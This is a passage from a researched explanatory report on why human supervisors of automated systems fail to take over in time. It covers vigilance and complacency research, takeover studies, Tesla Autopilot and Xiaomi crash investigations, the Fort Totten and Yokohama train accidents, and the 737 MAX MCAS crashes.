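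Green doubts that even this would have been enough for most people, because Herzberg wore dark clothes, approached from the side in an unlikely place and walked into the path of a fast car. Green also criticises how the police measured visibility. The officer in the test drove at only 5 mph and presumably knew that someone would be there, which is much easier than spotting a stranger at 45 mph. The car's forward cameras show Herzberg for only about the last two seconds, but investigators who visited the road at night could see considerably better than the video suggests.

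However, Green goes too far in concluding that Vasquez's looking away had no effect on the outcome. Even if an operator watching the road had braked too late to stop, slowing the car might have saved Herzberg's life. Full braking one second before impact would have reduced the car's speed to about 13 mph.

He also argues that Vasquez could expect a timely request to take over, because he regards the car as a level 3 system. Uber's procedures did not provide for one. Uber told operators to look for hazards themselves and intervene, which made the job harder than that of a level 3 driver. The Arizona State Law Journal article, which also calls the car level 3, asks whether anyone could reasonably have to respond instantly. An attentive operator would have had more than an instant, but Uber relied on operators to stay attentive lap after lap without checking whether they did.

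No criminal trial tested these arguments, because Vasquez's plea ended her case. Uber had already reached a settlement with Herzberg's family.

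## Why do drivers stop watching a system that usually works?

People are bad at watching for rare failures, and failures become rarer as a system becomes more reliable. Psychologists knew this long before carmakers sold driver assistance. In crash records, many drivers who failed to react had several seconds to do so, and many of them had their hands on the wheel.

### The clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching a radar screen for small blips. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the National Academies Press, describes how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

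Mackworth built a simulated display called the clock test. A pointer moved around a dial in equal steps, and the subject had to report the occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, at least half of the decline occurred in the first 15 minutes.

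The drop in detection is modest, but the starting level was not high either. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%. Those subjects had about 30 signals an hour to find. A driver may use an assistance system for weeks before it makes a dangerous mistake, and people detect rare signals less reliably. No laboratory session can run that long, so applying these results to driving is an extrapolation.

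It is also uncertain how closely watching a road resembles watching a clock. In a few experiments with very complex displays, where a signal could come from any of six to 36 sources, subjects missed many signals throughout, but their detection rate declined little or not at all over several hours. In other experiments, extra complexity made the decline worse.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may demand stronger evidence before they report one. Two papers published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions about this. A third possibility is that observers look away or think about something else for a while. The difference matters for drivers because a brighter warning light on a parked fire engine might help someone who has become less able to detect signals, but not someone looking at a phone.

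Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, an interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which is a bad sign for any safety system that relies on telling drivers to pay attention.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why engineers keep giving people this job anyway. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her paper is an argument and reports no new experiments.

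A designer who considers the human operator unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator still does the tasks the designer did not know how to automate, and also has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without practice. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so an operator who is out of practice needs to be more skilled than average. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to act at once doesn't have that time.

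Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work to argue that nobody can watch for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do this. But then somebody must notice when the alarm fails, and the operator won't if the alarm has worked for a long time. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, the operator can't check them as they happen and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

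Driving skill should fade more slowly than the skill of a plant operator who only monitors, because someone who uses assistance on the motorway still steers through town by hand. But a driver who has stopped watching lacks current knowledge just as much as the operator does, and on looking up has to work out what is ahead, what is alongside and how fast everything is moving.

The driver also faces a version of the checking problem, because a car that has not yet begun to brake for a stopped lorry may be about to. Waiting to find out uses up the time left to react, but braking early every time makes the system rather pointless. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, but a driver-assistance system that has missed the lorry keeps steering smoothly down the middle of the lane.

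Her advice on timing is stricter than current practice on the road. If a process can fail within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

### Complacency

The clock test gave people one dull task, but drivers usually have other things they could be doing. Experiments on automation complacency suggest that this makes a large difference to how well people monitor a system.

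In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. The subjects steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some subjects, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every 10 minutes for others.

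After about 20 minutes, the people whose automation behaved consistently were much worse at catching its failures. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. The experiment shows that people neglect a machine when they have something else to do and the machine behaves consistently, not that they are unable to monitor it.

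It is slightly surprising that automation with constant reliability had this effect whether that reliability was high or low. Drivers may therefore stop watching a car that behaves the same way on every commute, even if it is not especially good. Uber's test operator in Tempe had driven the same loop dozens of times.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies that followed. They concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not overcome it. On this account, complacent people are giving less attention to whatever seems to need it least, which is usually sensible but can be disastrous when the system fails.

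Better automation may make driver inattention harder to solve. A NASA presentation on automation failures argues that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. It proposes transparency, through displays that help people follow what the system is doing, but these can help only if the driver looks at them.

### How long taking over takes

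At 65 mph, a car covers about 58 metres in two seconds, 87 metres in three and 203 metres in seven. Takeover studies try to measure how far a car travels before its driver can take back control.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car in non-emergency conditions. The drivers were either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper when the request came. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* gives their takeover times as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph. At that speed, the fastest driver would have travelled about 60 metres before taking control, and the slowest about 800.

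The upper figure is a poor guide to emergencies, because these drivers had no reason to hurry. The spread is more useful. Drivers with a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) advises designers to plan for the whole range of drivers, since a warning long enough for the average person is too short for many others.

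Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average across experiments was roughly 2.7 seconds, or about 78 metres at 65 mph. Drivers responded sooner when:

- the situation was urgent
- they were not holding a device or doing something else that occupied their eyes
- they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment
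- the request came as a sound or vibration

Age had no consistent effect. Where the average was long, individual times also varied more.

The effect of earlier takeovers is a reason to distrust short average takeover times. A person in a simulator expects something to happen and may already have practised taking over that afternoon, whereas a driver on the way home from work does not expect it. Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020), also point out in their lecture *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the analysis used averages, so individual drivers could have been much slower, and that the drivers who crash are the outliers.

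The analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, but not how well they drove afterwards. Drivers who get a shorter warning tend to take over faster but handle the situation worse, so a quick response may be a sign of panic.

All of these times run from a request, which level 2 driver assistance often does not give.

### Mountain View

On 23 March 2018, five days after the crash in Tempe, Walter Huang was driving a Tesla Model X to work through Mountain View, California. He was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that combines lane steering with cruise control that follows the car in front. Autopilot steered out of the lane at an exit and into the paved triangle between the highway and the exit. With no car ahead to follow, it accelerated towards the 75 mph that Huang had set, and the car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, died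 of his injuries.

The NTSB found that Huang neither braked nor steered away. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds, during which it travelled about 170 metres. A game was active on his phone. The board's 2020 report gave the probable cause as Autopilot steering the car into the triangle because of the system's limitations, and Huang not responding because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. It also criticised Tesla's method of monitoring drivers, which measured the force of their hands on the steering wheel.

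Huang had told his family that the car had steered towards that same barrier before, so he knew about the fault there and still was not watching. Perhaps he had corrected the car often enough that the problem seemed manageable, but the records can't show what he was thinking.

### What NHTSA found in 956 Autopilot crashes

Huang's crash alone can't show whether he was unusual, but NHTSA examined far more crashes. According to NHTSA's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of Autopilot on 13 August 2021. It was originally concerned about Teslas that hit emergency vehicles at the scene of an earlier incident.

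Fortune (2022) reported the agency's early results in June 2022, when the investigation became an engineering analysis, EA22-002. Where video was available, drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicles for an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the crash. Many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the crash.

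NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes 489 of them, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The other 467 fell into three groups.

In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. These crashes killed 14 people. In another 145 crashes, the car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left its lane.

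In the remaining 111 crashes, the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to switch off the automatic steering, but the cruise control stayed on and kept the car at speed. The driver apparently did not realise that nobody was steering, and the car drifted off the road. In most of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the car left the road less than five seconds after the automatic steering switched off.

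NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the timing for 109 of the frontal crashes. The distances here are calculated for a steady 65 mph and a stationary hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | At least 290 m |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 145 to 290 m |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 58 to 145 m |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | Less than 58 m |

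Drivers in the takeover research took an average of 2.7 seconds to respond. A driver who took that long would cover 78 metres before braking and, braking at 7 m/s², another 60 metres before stopping, or about 138 metres in total. In the 59 crashes where the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, even an average response to a warning would probably have been quick enough.

But in 135 incidents for which NHTSA had data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% either did not steer or steered less than a second before impact. Slow takeover can't explain this, because most of these drivers had barely begun to take over.

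NHTSA started from crashes, so its figures leave out the cases where a driver intervened in time. Drivers without any assistance also hit things they should have seen, and the analysis does not compare them with drivers who had assistance. NHTSA also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, partly because Tesla receives data mostly on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

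NHTSA's case therefore rests on the circumstances of the crashes and on a comparison with other carmakers' systems. Autopilot was easy to switch on and did a lot of the driving, but did little to check that the driver was watching. It also resisted manual steering. When a driver corrected the steering in a Tesla, the automatic steering switched off, whereas in other makes the lane centring resumed after the correction. That could discourage Tesla drivers from steering while Autopilot was on. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

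The drivers in these crashes had generally passed Tesla's own checks for driver engagement. This is probably the investigation's most important finding, because it means the system counted them as engaged when they were not.

### The recall and the newer investigations

On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars, covering every model with any version of Autopilot. Tesla acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. It issued a software update with more prominent warnings and changes meant to reduce confusion about which functions were on.

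NHTSA closed EA22-002 on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query, RQ24009, the same day. It had learned of further crashes in cars with the update, and it was concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Drivers who switch off the reminders are likely to be those who find them annoying.

NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable assistance system, which also handles junctions and city streets. It is still a level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it. The Autopilot investigation largely left Full Self-Driving out. The 956 crashes in that investigation included 75 with the test version of Full Self-Driving, but the numbers add up only if all 75 were among the 489 crashes that NHTSA set aside.

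In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency was investigating whether the software can detect when its cameras cannot see properly and respond appropriately. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm is not working applies here, because if the software does not detect the problem with its cameras, only the driver can.

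NHTSA opened a second evaluation in October 2025, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights or entering the wrong lane. It is asking, among other things, whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. When the car itself suddenly turns into oncoming traffic, the driver can respond only once the turn begins, unlike with a stopped fire engine that is visible for eight seconds. Neither investigation is a finding that the system is defective.

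### Two to four seconds in China

In the Xiaomi SU7 crash, the system gave a warning and the driver responded, but the car still hit a concrete barrier. Three university students died in the crash, which happened on an expressway in Anhui province on the night of 29 March 2025. The car was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) with its driver assistance on. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead and diverted traffic to the other side of the road.

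Xiaomi, the electronics company that makes the SU7, published a timeline from the car's data. About eight minutes before the crash, the system warned the driver to keep their hands on the wheel. At 22:44:24 it warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. One second later the driver took over, steered and pressed the brake about a third of the way. The car hit the barrier between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28. Its last confirmed speed was about 97 km/h.

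The warning thus came two to four seconds before impact. A driver who braked as hard as possible one second after the warning would still have hit the barrier at about 85 km/h if it came two seconds before impact, but could have stopped if it came four seconds before. The actual driver took over faster than the average in Zhang's analysis, so reaction speed was not the main problem. The driver had to understand a lane closure at night, choose between steering and braking, and do it properly in the time left.

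An attentive driver might have noticed the roadworks before the software did. Xiaomi's timeline contains only the company's data and does not show how early the barrier and any warning signs were visible.

In April 2025 China's industry ministry called in carmakers and told them not to exaggerate what driver assistance can do. It also tightened its control over software updates. In September it published a draft mandatory safety standard for level 2 systems, planned to take effect in 2027. The draft would require cars to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. This requirement addresses what drivers do while using the system, whereas the April warning addressed what they believe about it.

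### Whose responsibility? The Benavides verdict

Tesla usually responds to such cases by saying that the driver is responsible, because the car warns drivers to stay attentive, they agree to do so, and they can override the system at any moment. A federal jury in Miami had to decide to what extent that argument relieved Tesla of responsibility.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at the end of the road at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

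Tesla had a stronger argument here than in many Autopilot cases. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted he was not looking. Tesla said no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to expect too much of it. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and believed it would brake for an obstacle.

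On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal and asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but she refused in February 2026.

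The jury therefore accepted most of Tesla's argument about the driver but still assigned Tesla some of the fault. That seems right. Under SAE International's levels, McGee was driving, and he chose to look for his phone. But Tesla could predict that some drivers would do this, and it decided where Autopilot would operate and how it would check on them. NHTSA called this problem "foreseeable misuse." A verdict is weak evidence about engineering, though, and another jury might have divided the fault differently.

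### Can a car keep its driver watching?

The oldest check on a driver's attention is whether their hands are on the wheel. The Autopilot crashes show the weakness of this check, since resting a hand on the wheel takes almost no attention. Having a hand there may still help a driver respond faster once they notice something.

A camera can check where the driver's face or eyes are pointing, which is a more direct sign of attention. It might have detected Huang looking at his phone, but it is less useful for a brief lapse like McGee's. If the system waits three seconds before sounding an alert, a car at 60 mph travels 80 metres in that time.

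Few carmakers combined these methods well when the IIHS first rated them in March 2024. The institute looked for monitoring of both gaze and hands, warnings that quickly became more insistent, and a lockout that kept a persistently inattentive driver from using the system for the rest of the trip. Of 14 systems, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The ratings are based on design, so they do not measure how many crashes a better system would prevent.

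Two IIHS studies from September 2024 followed drivers over about a month. In one, people using Volvo's assistance system were more likely to do something distracting than when they drove unaided. In the other, 14 people driving a Tesla with Autopilot learned how long they could look away or take their hands off the wheel before a reminder came, and how to respond before it escalated. The reminders briefly brought back their attention, but the drivers also timed other activities around them.

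Lockouts have the same problem, because a driver who answers every first reminder never triggers one, however little attention they pay in between. Lockouts probably work best against people who ignore warnings. A quick nudge of the wheel would be less effective against a system that responds to the total time spent looking away, but drivers might adapt to that as well.

The vigilance research gives some support for alerts that respond to what the driver is doing. Mackworth's subjects improved with feedback and interruptions, and a camera alert provides both. Training may also help, because people who practise with frequent signals keep detecting them better after they become rare. A driver could meet more failures in an hour in a simulator than in a year on the road. Making real cars fail more often would be a mistake because drivers would stop trusting them, as Bainbridge pointed out about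 operators in industrial plants.

Even a perfect camera would measure only where the driver is looking. The driver may be thinking about work, or may see a hazard and assume that the car has detected it too. For *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025) collected 277 clips of assisted cars making mistakes such as swerving, braking sharply or choosing the wrong lane. They also asked more than 400 people online to judge such scenes. They report that two-thirds of "drivers" failed to recognise the risk beforehand. "Drivers" here seems to mean the online participants, because the clips rarely showed how the real drivers reacted.

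People watching a clip cannot feel the car brake or swerve, as a driver can. But these viewers were not distracted by a phone or bored by a journey, and they knew they were supposed to assess the danger. Most of them still missed it, so a driver can be watching the road and not realise that it is time to take over.

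## Can a trained and attentive operator always take over?

A trained and attentive operator cannot always take over, because some faults stay hidden until it is too late to act, and some machines repeat a mistake after the operator has corrected it. Railways and airlines show this more clearly than roads do, because their operators are trained professionals and inattention explains less of what went wrong.

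### Fort Totten: a stopped train the system could not detect

At about 4:58 p.m. on 22 June 2009, a Metrorail train ran into the back of a stopped one near Fort Totten station in Washington, D.C. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train. Her train was in automatic mode, as Metrorail trains normally were. In this mode, a control system accelerates and brakes the train while the operator monitors it.

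NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains how the system located trains. The line consisted of sections called track circuits. A transmitter at one end of each section sent a coded signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. When a train entered, its wheels diverted the signal away from the receiver, and the system registered the section as occupied. The principle is fail-safe because a dead transmitter or a broken wire also keeps the signal from reaching the receiver, which stops the trains behind.

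The principle fails if the receiver picks up another signal that resembles the real one. At Fort Totten, the transmitter's electronics produced an unwanted signal, known as parasitic oscillation. It reached the receiver through the metal equipment racks instead of the rails, so a train's wheels could not divert it. Five days before the accident, a crew had replaced a trackside component, and technicians had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to get the circuit working. At that power, the unwanted signal was strong enough for the receiver to register it as the real one. From then on, the circuit failed to detect nearly all trains.

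Trains usually got through the faulty section anyway. They received no speed command there, which counted as an order to stop, but they coasted into the next section, where the system detected them again. Investigators found no record of any operator reporting a problem there. But on 22 June, train 214 entered the section at only about 25 mph because of congestion, and it stopped with its whole length inside. Its operator assumed he had stopped because of the train ahead. He was driving by hand, against the rules, because he did not trust the automatic system to stop properly at stations, but the circuit failed to detect trains in either mode.

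Train 112, behind him, had also stopped, and its operator announced that there was a train ahead. About 17 seconds later, the system registered the track as clear and sent a command for 55 mph.

Sight tests showed that she could have seen part of the stopped train, on a curve, from about 1,180 feet (360 metres). She had a full view only from 470 feet (143 metres), less than six seconds away at 55 mph. The board calculated these results for emergency braking:

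| When the operator brakes | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As soon as the train is fully visible | About 24 mph |
| Three seconds later | About 44 mph |
| Actual collision, estimated from the damage | 49 mph |

Investigators found the emergency brake applied, but her train had no data recorder, so they could not determine when she had applied it. The damage suggests that she applied it in the last three seconds.

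The NTSB concluded that the operator did not have enough time to stop once the train ahead was in full view. Part of it was visible earlier, however, and the board's figures imply a stopping distance of roughly 180 metres, so an operator who braked within about seven seconds of the first glimpse could have avoided the collision. But a train ahead was an ordinary sight at rush hour. She would have had to realise that this one was standing still and that her own train would not brake for it, after months in which the system had always done so. The board's finding of probable cause cites the faulty circuit and the transit authority's failure to use a test that would have found the fault, and does not mention the operator.

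That test existed because two other operators had taken over in time. In June 2005, a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect a stopped train in a tunnel. The operator of the following train saw it, noticed that his train was not slowing, and stopped about 50 feet short. His train then moved into the same section, the circuit also missed it, and the next operator stopped about 20 feet behind it. Engineers worked out that a circuit could fail to detect a train in the middle even if it detected trains at its ends, and the authority ordered technicians to test the middle too.

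None of the technicians investigators interviewed after the Fort Totten collision knew of the enhanced procedure. On 17 June 2009, a team tested the faulty circuit near the transmitter end, where it still worked, and judged it safe. Two alert operators had prevented a collision in 2005 and exposed a dangerous fault, but this protected later passengers only as long as the organisation acted on it.

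The control centre could not have helped. The circuit's failures set off alarms there, but there were about 8,000 such alarms a week across the system, or one every 75 seconds. The software classed them as minor and deleted them without requiring anyone to respond.

### Yokohama: a driverless train in the wrong direction

On 1 June 2019 a train on the driverless Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama, Japan, set off backwards from its terminus at Shin-Sugita and hit the buffers at 25 km/h (16 mph). The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously.

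The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021) traces the accident to one broken wire. Two wires carried the direction command to the motors, with current in the F wire meaning outbound and current in the R wire meaning inbound. The F wire had probably rubbed against the edge of a steel plate since the train was built in 2013. Vibration wore through the insulation, and the wire shorted and broke within the hour before the accident.

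The broken wire did not stop the train, because the motor controller kept the previous direction when neither wire carried current.

| Stage | F wire | R wire | Direction of the motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound trip, before the break | Live | Dead | Outbound |
| Same trip, after the break | Dead | Dead | Outbound, from memory |
| Return trip to Shin-Sugita | Dead | Live | Inbound |
| New outbound command at Shin-Sugita | Dead | Dead | Inbound, from memory |

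The ground equipment would not have let the train leave without confirmation that its direction had changed. The train sent that confirmation because it reported its direction from the pair of wires that selected the leading cab, and those were intact. The designers had originally meant to report the state of the F and R wires instead, but they dropped the idea because a train that overshoots a platform has to inch backwards. Its motors then briefly run against its official direction of travel, which would have looked like an error.

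Two more safeguards failed to detect the movement in time. The function for detecting reverse running compared the rotation of the wheels with the command on the F or R wire, so it had no command to check against when both wires were dead. The protection against overrunning the end of the track used an antenna in the car furthest from the buffers, which reached the protected zone only after the other end of the train had hit the buffers and moved another 86 millimetres.

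About eight seconds passed between the start and the impact. The two dispatchers on duty received no earlier alarm and learned of the accident from an emergency-brake signal and a passenger's call. Even a dispatcher watching that platform on a monitor would have had little time to understand what was happening and stop the train.

A driver on board would have had a much better chance of stopping the train in time. Anyone in the cab would have felt almost at once that the train was moving the wrong way. At the recorded rate of acceleration, a driver who braked moderately within four seconds would have stopped well short of the buffers. The Japan Transport Safety Board similarly says that the crew of a staffed train is expected to notice such a movement, so the equipment on an unstaffed train has to detect it.

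That did not require a driver. Six other Japanese operators of driverless trains already compared several direction signals, including the one at the motors, and kept the train still if the signals differed. After the accident, the Seaside Line changed its trains so that the motors run only when exactly one of the two wires is live, and the emergency brake comes on if a train moves while neither wire is live.

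The manufacturer had combined parts that were harmless in other trains. Ordinary trains also used a motor controller with a memory, but their circuits withheld power if the direction command was missing. The line's older trains had no such memory. Neither the railway nor the vehicle manufacturer had studied what the memory would do if a wire broke, and they disagreed about who was responsible for checking how the parts worked together.

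### The 737 MAX: corrections that lasted five seconds

The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were paying attention. In both, they were flying by hand and struggling against a function that kept pushing the nose down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people.

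The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic flight control in a conventional airliner. It did not fly the aircraft by itself and did not work while the autopilot was on. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal surface at the tail.

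The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. On the Lion Air flight the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and on the Ethiopian flight about 59 degrees higher. Comparing the two readings on either flight would have shown that at least one sensor was wrong.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS moved it more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they did not fully correct. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, calls MCAS "undisclosed", so these pilots presumably did not know it existed.

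The same aircraft had behaved this way on its previous flight, but a different crew landed it safely. After several of these movements, they noticed the pattern and used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When the captain switched the motor back on, the problem returned, so he disconnected the motor again for the rest of the flight. Taking over was possible, but even this crew needed several repetitions to find the right response.

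The Ethiopian crew also found the cutout switches, but by then the stabiliser was pushing the nose down so strongly that they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The flight data show two brief electric corrections about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that they had switched the motor back on to get the nose up. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Knowing how to disconnect the system was not enough, because the crew also had to move the stabiliser back.

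### What certification assumed about the pilots

Before an airliner can enter service, its manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, how dangerous each possible failure would be. The classes run from "minor" through "major" and "hazardous" to "catastrophic", and a higher class brings stricter design requirements. Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", on the assumption that pilots would:

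- readily recognise the movement
- counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength
- immediately adjust the trim to relieve the force on the controls
- follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if it continued

FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. It even said pilots would act so promptly that the extra force on the controls would not last for any significant time.

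Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, which would also have set off other warnings. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook from take-off to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings differed. The simulator pilots had one clear symptom, while the real crews had to work out which of several problems to deal with first. On all three flights, including the one that landed safely, the pilots' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions.

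Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, reports that the Indonesian investigation also found maintenance problems and pilot errors. Those errors contributed to the accident, but they don't support the assumption that a trained and attentive operator can always take over. A safety assessment that relies on people to contain a failure has to allow for the mistakes trained people make during one.

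In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, accounting for how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots. If pilots might not act as the company had assumed, Boeing should change the design, procedures or training to limit the consequences, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). The board wanted similar reassessments for most other passenger aircraft, and better methods for testing such assumptions during certification. It also called for tools to help pilots see which failure matters most.

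Under these recommendations, pilots would still help contain failures, but the manufacturer would have to show that they can. Uber similarly relied on its test driver in Tempe to do any emergency braking, but no regulator required it to show that the driver could.

### Where more attention would have helped

The accidents involve five distinct obstacles, and attention does not help equally with each.

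| Obstacle | Example | What closer attention could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is invisible | The Metrorail system registered an occupied track as clear | Nothing until the stopped train came into view |
| The time is too short | Full view of the stopped train from 470 feet | A slower impact, or no impact if the operator had acted on the first glimpse |
| Alarms compete | Several alerts at once in the MAX cockpits | Little, since the pilots were already attending to them |
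| The machine acts again | MCAS, five seconds after each correction | Earlier recognition of the pattern, as on the first Lion Air flight |
| Nobody is aboard | The reversing train in Yokohama | Very little from a control room with no alarm |

Several of these obstacles can occur together. In Tempe, the software delayed braking without alerting Vasquez, so even an attentive driver would not have known that the car had detected an emergency. A remote operator may face most of the same obstacles and can also give the vehicle incorrect guidance.

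The Fort Totten collision is the weakest evidence that attention isn't enough, because nobody knows exactly when the operator recognised the danger. The 737 MAX crashes are much stronger evidence, because the crews noticed within seconds that something was wrong and kept intervening, but still lost control.

### How much these cases say about automation

These four accidents were selected because automation failed, so they cannot show how often it fails. Automatic trains and autopilots have carried passengers safely for decades. The Seaside Line had run without drivers since 1994, and the Japanese investigators knew of no earlier case of an unmanned train running in reverse. MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, so the MAX crashes are not evidence against autopilots.

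But a good record does not necessarily carry over to a new design. For most of those 25 years the Seaside Line used its older trains, which could not have failed in this way, and the new model entered service in 2011.

A human driver may not have enough time to react either. On 5 September 2019, three months after the Seaside Line accident, an express train with a driver at the controls hit a lorry in Yokohama. The lorry driver died and 77 people on the train were injured. According to Jiji Press' *非常ブレーキ「1.8秒以内」 現場前の信号、反応「困難」* (2021), the train driver would have had to apply the emergency brake within 1.8 seconds of a flashing stop signal becoming visible. The driver braked after about four seconds and used the weaker service brake. Poles beside the track may have hidden the signal, and the railway's rules did not specify which brake to use.

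## When is stopping the wrong thing for a driverless car to do?

Stopping is the wrong choice when a driverless car would block an ambulance, or when fast traffic could not avoid the car. But moving out of the way can be worse if the software has misunderstood what is around the car. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi hit a woman, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over.

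### Why stopping is the default

The case for the minimal risk condition is that a car that moves less has fewer chances to hit something. How a car reaches that condition depends on which of its systems still work. Cruise (2024), the robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, ranked faults by severity in a regulatory filing. A car with a moderate fault pulled over to the side of the road. If it lost part of its main driving functions, it slowed gradually and steered away from places such as intersections. If it lost all of them, it stopped quickly in its lane, so the most serious faults could leave it in an intersection or a similar place.

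The policy works only if other people can cope with a stationary vehicle. A driver approaching from behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph, but about 104 metres from 65 mph, so a stopped car is much easier to avoid on a slow city street than on a fast road. Drivers can also fail to react to something they had several seconds to see, as the Autopilot crashes into parked emergency vehicles show. Even on a slow street, the policy fails if someone urgently needs the space.

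### The crash at Fifth and Market

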